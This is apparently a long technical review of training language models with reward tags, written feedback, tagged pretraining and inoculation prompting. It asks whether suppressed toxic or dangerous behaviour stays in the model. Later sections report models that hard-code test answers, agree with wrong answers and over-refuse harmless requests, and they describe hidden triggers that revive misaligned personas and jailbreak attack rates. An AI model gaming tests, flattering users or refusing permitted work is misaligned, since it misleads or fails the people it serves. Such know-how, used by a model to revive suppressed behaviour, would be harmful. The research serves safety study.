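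Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving TOLE 8.2 and Quark 7.9 out of 10 for avoiding toxicity and giving both the same marks for fluency and for staying on topic. The fairest evidence for token-level rewards comes from a version of TOLE that used the same intervals and noise but scored whole sentences, and learned much more slowly.

To control several qualities at once, Li and colleagues train a small network to weight each scorer for each token. They tested it on restaurant reviews with a required sentiment, cuisine and tense. The reviews had the right tense 90% of the time, but only 71% when TOLE gave the scorers equal weight. A rival method that combined learned prompts got the tense right 62% of the time, though its text was much more fluent as measured by perplexity (22 compared with TOLE's 41, where lower is better). One of TOLE's sample reviews includes the words "your face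 tremb for making a burrito place".

A token-level reward can also take more computation than its gains justify. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a different kind on mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, generated four continuations from each cut, and rewarded each segment for raising the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than with GRPO alone. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, the method made only 50 updates while GRPO made 584, and it finished 14.3 points behind. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points behind.

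TOLE's classifier reads the text already written and needs no continuations, so it should add much less computation. But Li and colleagues measure speed in training steps, and Singh and colleagues' results show how misleading that measure can be. Other sources of token rewards that take little computation look more promising. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) extracts them from an existing model that scores reasoning steps. Adding them to GRPO improved two models that had stopped improving with rewards for final answers alone.

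### Training on written feedback

Unlike a score or a label such as "Bad", a written comment can name a specific fault. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tried this for summarization by having GPT-3.5 describe each summary in ten words or fewer. A typical comment was "Accurate but lacks coverage and context". After six rounds, the model's score on the reward model had fallen slightly, from 2.89 to 2.82, and GPT-4 rated its summaries no better than the starting model's.

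They suspect that the feedback was unreliable, because GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent when it chose from a short list. The comments may also have been too varied. With five fixed labels, a fifth of the samples get the best one. If 1,000 different phrases of praise shared that fifth, each would apply to one sample in 5,000. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for return conditioning weakens in proportion, so the method depends on the model generalising across phrases that mean much the same thing.

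Later work had more success. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on comments from GPT-5-nano to produce what they call a feedback-conditional policy. Bayes' rule gives the policy's target as it does for Quark, with a comment in place of the tag. Luo and colleagues show that conditioning on praise is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the chance that the answer earns that praise. If two answers are equally likely at first and earn the praise 90% and 30% of the time, the model should choose them 75% and 25% of the time. If only lucky answers receive a comment, conditioning on it would still favour lucky answers, as with a noisy rater.

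Training begins with answers from the original model, each preceded by its comment. In later rounds, the model generates answers after a positive comment, GPT-5-nano writes new comments on them, and the model trains on the results. Each round uses only fresh samples. The average accuracies, over five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning, were:

| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
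|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Written feedback, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Written feedback, with repeated rounds | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Most of the gain in mathematics comes from the repeated rounds, and the final model performs about as well as GRPO. The 0.3-point lead is too small to be meaningful, especially since changing one batch setting moved the new method's result from 35.3% to 38.7%. GRPO also learned from GPT-5-nano's scores in this test. For mathematics problems, it usually learns from answers checked by a program, which give a cleaner signal.

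The first stage of Luo and colleagues' method needs an answer key, although they say the method requires no verifier or data filtering. This stage discards prompts for which all eight sampled answers are right or all are wrong, then picks one right and one wrong answer for comment from each remaining prompt.

The model learned to use the comments. On one mathematics test, it scored 68.5% after a positive comment and 17.1% after one that called the answer incoherent. A standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 stayed between 76% and 78% whichever comment it was told to expect. Familiar words therefore had little effect until the model learned how they related to its answers.

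Repeated rounds could also reinforce an unwanted trait. When the positive comments included praise for being concise, answers became shorter from round to round and training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed this, but someone had to notice the problem first.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, places ALT and the feedback-conditional policy in the same family and warns that such models may follow incorrect criticism. ALT and the method of Luo and colleagues both learn to reproduce the output that received the comment, including its faults, so the survey is mistaken when it describes ALT as learning to turn criticism into corrections.

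*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to learning from corrections. The model answers a question, reads a critique and tries again. One method then trains the model to be more likely to give the improved answer on the first try, without the critique. In another, the model also learns to predict the critique. Neither method needs a tag or comment when the model is used.

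With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on a set of logic puzzles was 37% after GRPO, 80% after learning from the improved answers and 88% after learning to predict critiques. On a standard mathematics test, the scores were much closer, at 53%, 55% and 57%. Replacing the critiques with a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gave worse results, so their content mattered. However, the critiques came from a 235-billion-parameter model and could pass on knowledge that the smaller model had no way to learn from GRPO's rewards alone.

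### Comparisons with current training methods

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The only comparison with DPO here comes from ALT's dialogue test, where ALT produced fewer harmful replies than a publicly available DPO model and was nearly as helpful. But more than 70% of the DPO model's replies reached the 256-token limit, and ALT also had the advantage of training on GPT-3.5's own categories.

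No direct comparison of Quark's reward tags with DPO or GRPO has turned up. Luo and colleagues compare written feedback with GRPO but don't include numbered tags or DPO. Song and colleagues leave feedback-conditioned policies out of their main comparison, and Ramnath and colleagues don't test MARIO against PPO or DPO. Conditioning on feedback can match GRPO in at least one setting, but it is unclear whether Quark's simpler tags could do the same on a current model.

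## Tagging unwanted text during pretraining

Quark and its successors start from a model that has already learned to write unwanted text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) moved the tags into pretraining, so a model learns which sentences are good or bad while it is still learning to write.

### A tag before every sentence

A scorer rates every sentence in the training corpus, or every line if the corpus is code. A "good" token goes in front of each sentence whose score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" token goes in front of the others. The model trains on the tagged text with the ordinary next-token loss. After training, generation begins with the good token.

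Tagged pretraining is much simpler than Quark. The model trains on a fixed corpus, never on its own samples, and uses only two tags. It needs no KL penalty because there is no earlier model to stay close to. The good tag also keeps the same meaning throughout training, whereas Quark's best tag becomes more selective as better samples enter the pool. Tagged pretraining can therefore teach a model to write like the better part of its corpus, but it has no way to improve the model beyond that.

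If the model learned perfectly, the good tag would rule out bad sentences altogether, as Quark's best tag would without the KL penalty. But the training loss also covers the tags, so the model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, and it could write a bad tag halfway through a text and follow it with a bad sentence. For ordinary prose, Korbak and colleagues therefore stopped the model from generating either tag after the first one. They also left the tags off 1% of the training sentences, which slightly improved the model's predictions of untagged text.

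### The experiments and the rival methods

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They had three tasks:

- **Toxicity.** The open classifier Detoxify scored sentences from the Pile, a public collection of text. The threshold was very strict, at a toxicity probability of about 0.0006.
- **Personal information.** A program looked for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in text from the same collection. One such detail made a sentence bad.
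- **Python style.** Another program checked code against PEP 8, the style guide for the Python language. One violation made a line bad.

They compared tagging with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering drops every document whose average score is too low and repeats the remaining documents until the model has seen as many tokens.
- Unlikelihood training imitates good sentences and lowers the probability of each token in bad ones.
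- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each sentence by exp(reward/β), so bad sentences count for less.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a prediction of the reward.

Tagged pretraining reduced mean toxicity by a factor of 13, from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011, across 4,096 samples generated without a prompt. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat tagging on Python style. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but achieved little on the other two tasks. As in Quark's experiments, the same scorer rated both the training text and the generated samples.

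The two weighted losses reduced unwanted text only slightly. For toxicity, this was largely because the model still learned to imitate insults at about a third of the normal strength. The reward was minus the toxicity probability and β was 1, so the weights ranged from exp(0) = 1 for a harmless sentence to exp(−1) = 0.37 for the most toxic one possible.

### What tagging cost in ability

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues tested how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a far larger model. Tagging gave the best combination of low toxicity and good prediction. They also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE, with these average scores:

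| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tagging | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Tagging stayed within a point of standard pretraining in both columns. The weighted losses did much worse in the toxicity column, where an untrained model would score 53.4, but the weights may have little to do with this. In the toxicity runs, the weighted methods used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. In the personal-information runs, where all the methods used the same batch size, the gap nearly disappeared.

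Tagging did less well on code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, standard pretraining did better than every method that used feedback. Measured by the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, filtering and both weighted losses matched or beat tagging, but only filtering caught up with standard pretraining.

The way the researchers generated the programs may have contributed. During training, almost every line of code had a tag in front of it. In the style test, the model could write a good tag before each new line. In the HumanEval test, it got one good tag at the start and couldn't add others, so it had to write whole programs in a format it had rarely seen. Korbak and colleagues don't test this explanation.

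### Prompts chosen to cause trouble

Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would draw out unwanted text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. They did this because samples generated without a prompt are weak evidence of how a model responds to users who try to provoke it. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models' average scores were far lower than those of the standard models, sometimes by a factor of about ten. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method for toxicity but the least robust for personal information.

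Scores were still rising after the tenth round for every method, so a longer search would probably have found more effective prompts. The averages also don't show the worst cases. The most effective toxicity prompt drew a mean score of 0.96 from the standard model and only 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, tagging made successful prompts rarer, but the most effective prompt scored 0.058 against the tagged model and 0.036 against the standard one.

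### Tagging from the start or only at the end

The usual practice is to pretrain on everything and correct the model afterwards. To test this approach, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and switched to tagged text for the rest. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. There was also a clear gap for toxicity. They conclude that it is better to teach a model good behaviour from the start than to let it learn bad behaviour and then try to make it unlearn that behaviour.

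The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the models that started late also saw less tagged text. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require two runs with equal amounts of tagged text, placed early in one and late in the other. The late starters were also at a disadvantage because adding two new tokens to a half-trained model disrupted it for about 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shortest run.

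The result also does not show that tagged pretraining beats Quark, because the late training used sentences from the corpus rather than the model's own samples. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) states the finding more cautiously, writing that feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than feedback used only in supervised fine-tuning.

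### Tags as warnings

Newer work often trains the model to predict the tag as a warning about the surrounding text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM this way. They inserted a special token at random in 5% of positions, only in unsafe passages. When SafeLM generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

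SafeLM's corpus also contained harmful text rewritten with explanations of its dangers, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and moral lessons in the style of web pages. Maini and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time. They then gave each model safety training and fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to wear away safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards:

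| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The tags and SafeBeam together cut the rate by more than half, but the other data had already halved it. The paper also claims that warning tags gave a rate of about 8% when used in pretraining and about 30% when used only in later fine-tuning. The 8% appears to come from the full recipe, including the other data, and the 30% from a model with standard pretraining, so the difference isn't due to the timing of the tags alone.

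Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, object that a randomly placed tag can come before the content it is meant to flag. They instead add the label "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of up to about 100 words. An end-of-text token follows every "unsafe", so the model learns to stop after labelling its own output unsafe. Their main 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, resisted every attack they tried better than SafeLM did, and it needed no special search procedure.

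That robustness depends on precautions taken by the company that runs the model. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers added a few of their own safety examples to the training data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the success rate of fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7% to 79.5%.

A tag can also be a written comment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of their documents. Each reflection judges the preceding text against a written set of values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, and using only one kind gave worse results. Their models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than models trained on the same corpus with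 or without its harmful documents.

Minder and colleagues also found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models of the same size. When they replaced SafeLM's later training with their own, this rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's safety therefore seems to come from refusing too often.

### When to introduce the tags

These newer results only partly support starting as early as possible. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied SafeLM's recipe to 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. They trained on safe text alone at first, then added the tags and other safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting at 0% was best with SafeBeam, which relies on the model having learned exactly what the warning token means. With ordinary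 sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models.

The advantage of starting early also depends on what the tags are for. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, reflections added only at the end of pretraining protected against jailbreaks at least as well as reflections used throughout. But only reflections used throughout changed which choices the larger model favoured in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. On that test, the early start was ahead by about 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger one. Both versions learned from the same reflections, so this is cleaner evidence for early training than the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, although it concerns written comments rather than two-valued tags.

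Li, Tang and colleagues compared including verdicts in both pretraining and later training with including them only in later training. The model trained with verdicts in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe responses, while the other model recognised 80%. The gap narrowed as model size increased, so the researchers suggest that larger models might need verdicts in only the last part of the corpus.

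### Quality tags

Researchers have also tagged pretraining text for quality or origin, usually to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text and improved the average test results of 1.6-billion-parameter models on three corpora. Choosing a suitable address when using the model also made harmful output less likely, much as a good tag does. *Introspective X Training* (2026) is closer to Quark because it uses five labels, from "low" to "high", written as ordinary words before each document.

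How detailed tags should be depends on their purpose. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores sped up pretraining, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Coarse tags seem to work better for controlling toxicity. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) lowered a model's toxicity probability by 36% with two fixed labels, "toxicity: 0.1" and "toxicity: 0.5", but by only 7% when they wrote out each text's exact score. Using two labels gives the model many examples of each, an advantage Quark's bins share.

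Tags can do harm when the model later has to work without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that training with tags makes a model worse at inferring the tag's information from a short text. One remedy is to finish training on untagged text, as the web-address method does for the last tenth of training.

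### Whether tagging still beats filtering

Prabhumoye and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of tagging and filtering, using models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Their best method put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most of the clearly harmless texts, and a matching sentence before most of the toxic ones. Their filter replaced the toxic texts, about 4% of the corpus, with harmless ones. With the non-toxic sentence before each prompt, the toxicity probability was 61% lower than after standard pretraining, averaged over four smaller set-ups, and 69.5% lower for the largest model. Filtering lowered it by 17% and 19.6%, respectively.

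Tagging worked much better here than in the earlier attempt by Gehman and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 on marked documents and saw very little improvement. One likely reason is the larger amount of tagged text. But almost all of the benefit depended on giving the model the instruction when it was used. Without the instruction, the tagged models were less effective than filtering.

Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences but filtered whole documents, which may have made filtering look worse than it needed to. If one sentence in a ten-sentence document is an insult, a document filter must either discard the nine harmless sentences or keep the insult. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that filtering passages of about 2,000 tokens lowered the toxicity probability by 16%, compared with 4.6% for filtering whole documents, although only the passage filter replaced the text it removed.

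*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. In tests that removed medical knowledge, models trained with the token filter could still learn when to refuse medical questions, whereas a model trained with a document filter generalised poorly. Token filtering therefore avoids one of the faults of document filtering that made tagging attractive.

Filtering has another weakness when models are tested on compliance with harmful requests rather than the toxicity of their ordinary output. A model that has never seen harmful requests has had no chance to learn how to respond to them. In SafeLM's ablation, training on only the safest text made the model more compliant. Sam and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SafeLM, likewise found that safe text alone produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling.

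Li, Tang and colleagues demonstrate a second reason in an artificial world of invented facts about drugs. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. Naming a drug in answer to a request for something that causes heart failure counts as harmful. They trained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this corpus and then attacked them, either by writing the start of the model's answer or by fine-tuning it on harmless data:

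| Pretraining data | Success of prewritten answers | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mention of dangerous effects removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The filtered model could still work out harmful answers by reversing safe facts. Removing those facts as well stopped the attacks but made the model much less useful. The best version combined filtering with tags, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between them. Li, Tang and colleagues' larger models also combined the two, since their corpus had already been filtered.

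No published test seems to compare plain good and bad tags with equally fine-grained filtering in a model larger than 8.3 billion parameters. Compute is unlikely to decide the choice between them, because both methods require scoring the whole corpus. Some large developers have tried tags. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, which had good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. Others still use filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing sexual content and personal information from the corpus and leaving the rest of the safety work to later training.

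## What remains in the model after the behaviour is suppressed

A Quark-trained model writes less toxic text when the best reward tag comes before the prompt. It also learns to imitate low-scoring samples under low tags, so anyone who can choose the tag can make it write toxic text. Even under the best tag, the KL penalty keeps suppressed words possible.

The text under the low tags becomes milder as the pool improves. By the end of the toxicity run, the bin with the worst tag held 272,000 texts, of which the original model could have written at most 85,000, so the model had written at least two-thirds of the bin when given the best tag. But the model hasn't necessarily forgotten the harsher text, because the early insults stay in training under the worst tag, diluted with milder text.

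### Deleting the low tags before release

Lu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Each tag is one row in the model's embedding table, so a developer can erase the rows for the low bins before releasing the model. They count this as an advantage over some other reward-based methods. They concede that erasing the rows doesn't fully solve the problem, but they expect it to make unwanted output rarer, because low tags reliably produced low-scoring text in their experiments. They also say that Quark can't guarantee safety or an absence of toxicity.

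The link between tags and scores shows that the tags control the model's output while they are in place, but not what the model can do without them. In GPT-2 large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, so erasing four tags removes 5,120 of 774 million parameters, or about one in 150,000. Quark trains all the parameters on the low-scoring text, and erasing the tags leaves the remaining parameters unchanged. Lu and colleagues compare the tags to learned prompts that developers can tune efficiently for a task, so someone with the weights could probably learn replacements for the deleted tags.

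The deletion also protects against only a narrow kind of misuse. With the best tag, the model gives the same output whether or not the other tags' rows exist. In a hosted service, the provider can add the best tag itself, so users can't pick another. The deletion matters mainly when a developer publishes the weights, and even then anyone who wants toxic text can run the original GPT-2. Users of published weights can also leave out the tag. The main toxicity results all use the best tag, so they don't show how the model behaves without one.

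Nobody seems to have tested this deletion on a Quark-trained model or studied how such a model suppresses toxicity internally. The available evidence comes from studies of other methods.

### What DPO left in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They first looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic words. They trained a simple classifier on 561,808 labelled comments to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, with 94% accuracy. The classifier gave them a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to toxicity. They also found individual neurons whose output points in nearly the same direction and makes swear words and insults more likely.

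DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extreme text. Yet none of the neurons' weights had changed much, including those of the toxic neurons. Small shifts across many layers added up, so the model's internal state activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. When they reversed the effect, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value.

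Nearly unchanged weights alone are weak evidence that the model can still produce toxic text, since small changes can have large effects. The reversal is much stronger evidence. It required no new training on toxic text, so the ability must still have been in the model.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) correct part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which examines GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took each original model and set only its toxic neurons to the activity levels measured after DPO. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type, with roughly half contributing less to toxicity than before and the other half more. The weights again stayed almost the same. The study changes the account of where the suppression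 happens, but it gives no reason to think that DPO deletes the ability to produce toxic text.

This evidence applies to Quark only by analogy. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term common in such methods keeps the changes small and spread out, and Quark has a KL penalty too. But DPO makes rejected text less likely, whereas Quark trains the model to write it under a low-reward tag, so I expect a Quark-trained model to keep at least as much of the ability to produce such text as a DPO-trained one. Researchers could check this in the model Lu and colleagues released by comparing its internal activity under the best and worst tags.

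### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A model that learns bad behaviour under a tag may still show some of it when the tag is absent. The best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, which relies on this effect being small. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on flawed examples with an instruction to produce the flaw added to each training prompt, then tested them without the instruction. They wanted the models to learn the useful part of the examples and produce the flaw only on request.

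They tried this in four settings:

- **Coding.** The example solutions passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer.
- **Restaurant reviews.** Every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating, which taught a false shortcut for predicting sentiment.
- **Arithmetic.** The user's proposed answer was always right and the assistant always praised it, which taught the model to agree with wrong answers too.
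- **Reddit replies.** The replies were both persuasive and toxic.

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four tests. In the coding test, two of the four instructions tried led a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on cheating solutions to write correct programs more often than it had before training. For the Reddit replies, four of the five instructions lowered harassment more than adding a safety instruction only at test time.

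Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better during training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. The training loss may explain why. Training has little left to change when an instruction already makes a bad answer likely, but it has to change the model much more when the answer is still unlikely. Some of that change may then show up when the instruction is absent.

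A new reward tag starts with no meaning, so it has no such advantage. It depends on a second effect, in which the model associates any fixed pattern in the training prompts with whatever it learns alongside that pattern. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) summarises an analysis by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who found that this effect explains part of inoculation's published success. Irrelevant patterns reproduced a substantial share of the benefit, and rewording the instruction from example to example usually reduced that benefit. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse than relevant ones, so both effects probably contribute.

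The method is also brittle. In the arithmetic test, an instruction worked far better when it began "Behave as if" than when it began "Respond as if". In early experiments with the coding and Reddit data, longer training seemed to weaken the protection. Two of the six models became more likely to produce the bad behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Even so, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

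### Prompts that act like the missing tag

A model can pass ordinary tests that leave out the instruction and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this using emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would. When asked for its name in the training format, the model identified as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten more copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time. With it, nearly all answers gave his name, excluding those from one copy in which inoculation had failed. Telling the model never to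 adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers. When the training instruction was worded differently, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

A model can also learn such a trigger when nobody has added a tag. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they instructed it in a system prompt to format its answers like code. Something similar could happen with Quark, which sorts samples from all prompts together. Hostile prompts will therefore tend to appear with low tags in training. If a user leaves out the best tag, a hostile prompt might have much the same effect as a low tag.

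One finding is more encouraging for Quark, which trains on the model's own samples. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers from its own outputs, the exact training instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's outputs. Similar and opposite instructions no longer led to any misaligned answers. But training on its own outputs gave Qwen3-32B no substantial protection, so this isn't a dependable fix.

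Filtering out prompts with suspicious wording may not be enough either. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one it had in training. Similarity between these states predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. The finding fits the result for tagged pretraining, where an automated search still found prompts that made the models produce unwanted text.

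*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the flawed behaviour by mixing in clean examples. The flawed examples keep the inoculation instruction, while the clean ones come with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that negate the instruction. The model therefore sees good behaviour paired with many of the prompts that might otherwise become accidental triggers. Quark's higher bins also provide good examples, but always under another tag, so they don't teach the model how to behave without a tag.

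### Removing a token after training

Behaviour tied to a token that users can't type should be harder to trigger by accident. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They first trained it on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when a new "quarantine" token is present and behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, with prompts that contained the token.

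Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents or the token. But putting the ordinary word "quarantine" in the same place in the prompt raised the rate to 51%, while "simulation" raised it to 43% and "sandbox" to 38%. None of these words had any effect before the fine-tuning. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced dangerous advice more than this method did.

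Africa and Holmes came closest to testing the deletion that Lu and colleagues proposed. They added a new token to a frozen model and trained only the token's embeddings, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without an unwanted trait. They then fine-tuned the model on a set of examples, half of them clean, and used the token as the entire system prompt for the flawed ones. Finally, they removed the token from the model.

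Africa and Holmes applied the method to three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. For dangerous advice on sports and finance, the most effective of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score by at most 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they put the token back, the trait returned. Deleting the token can therefore be very effective at stopping ordinary prompts from eliciting the behaviour in some settings, but the behaviour remains in the model.

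Whether this supports deleting Quark's tags depends on how the token acquires its meaning. Africa and Holmes also tried tokens that skipped the first stage of training. One was a copy of the embedding for "thing", and on two of the three models, typing "thing" brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token itself. Another had a random embedding, and on one model, typing the letter "z" was enough to bring the trait back. Quark's tags also begin without a meaning, but fine-tuning changes them, whereas these tokens stayed fixed. Quark's tags may therefore end up further from ordinary words, but only a direct test could show this.

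Deleting the worst tag isn't practical for ALT, the variant of Quark that uses words as tags. That tag is "very toxic", which any user can type, and a developer can't remove those words without damaging the model's vocabulary.

The new token also failed on the task most like Quark's. Africa and Holmes trained the models on toxic Reddit replies and scored their harassment from 0 to 1 with prompts that didn't ask for it:

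| Model | No inoculation | English instruction and clean examples | New token, later removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.247 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.228 | 0.195 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.088 | 0.203 | 0.197 |

Training with the token reduced harassment only slightly on two models and more than doubled it on the third. It also failed to stop models from agreeing with wrong answers, even though no typed prompt came close to reproducing the token's effect. In these cases, the behaviour also appeared in normal use, without the token, so removing the token couldn't help. The results may be worse than Quark's would be, because the models were trained in a single round on other people's toxic replies and had no tag for good replies to guide them at test time.

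### What deleting the behaviour would require

Gradient routing comes closer to actually deleting the behaviour. During fine-tuning, it sends the updates from flagged bad examples into a separate set of parameters, which the developer later removes. In Africa and Holmes's main tests, it leaked less than their token did in 11 of 12 task-model combinations. On the Reddit task, it lowered harassment to 0.038 for Qwen and 0.045 for OLMo. But it also removed more of what the models were supposed to learn than the token did. On sports advice, Gemma included historical background, a desired trait, in 13% of answers with gradient routing and 89% with the token.

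A developer could try gradient routing with Quark's low bins, but the model might then learn less about grammar and relevance from low-scoring text. Gradient routing would also remove only what the model learned from the low bins during fine-tuning, not the ability to write toxic text that GPT-2 had already learned in pretraining.

Cases collected by Yoon and colleagues show that attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model haven't proved durable either. So Quark is not unusual in leaving an ability behind, but it is one of the few methods that train the model to use that ability on request.

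Some developers may prefer to keep the ability. Lee, Han and Yun marked hazardous biology text with a special token, then taught models to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse them without it. On one 14-billion-parameter model, this cut correct answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions from 79.2% to 17.9%. RMU, an unlearning method that alters the model's internal representations, cut them to 22.9% and did slightly more damage to general and biological knowledge. When the models wrote out their answers, the RMU model rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers. Even so, 13.8% of its responses contained usable hazardous detail, compared with 6.9% for the token method.

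These tests measure suppression and don't show which method would better survive further fine-tuning. They also assume that attackers have no access to the weights. Within those limits, models that retained more of the knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones. That is a good reason to keep knowledge of biology, where the same facts can help or harm, but a weaker reason to keep the ability to write insults.
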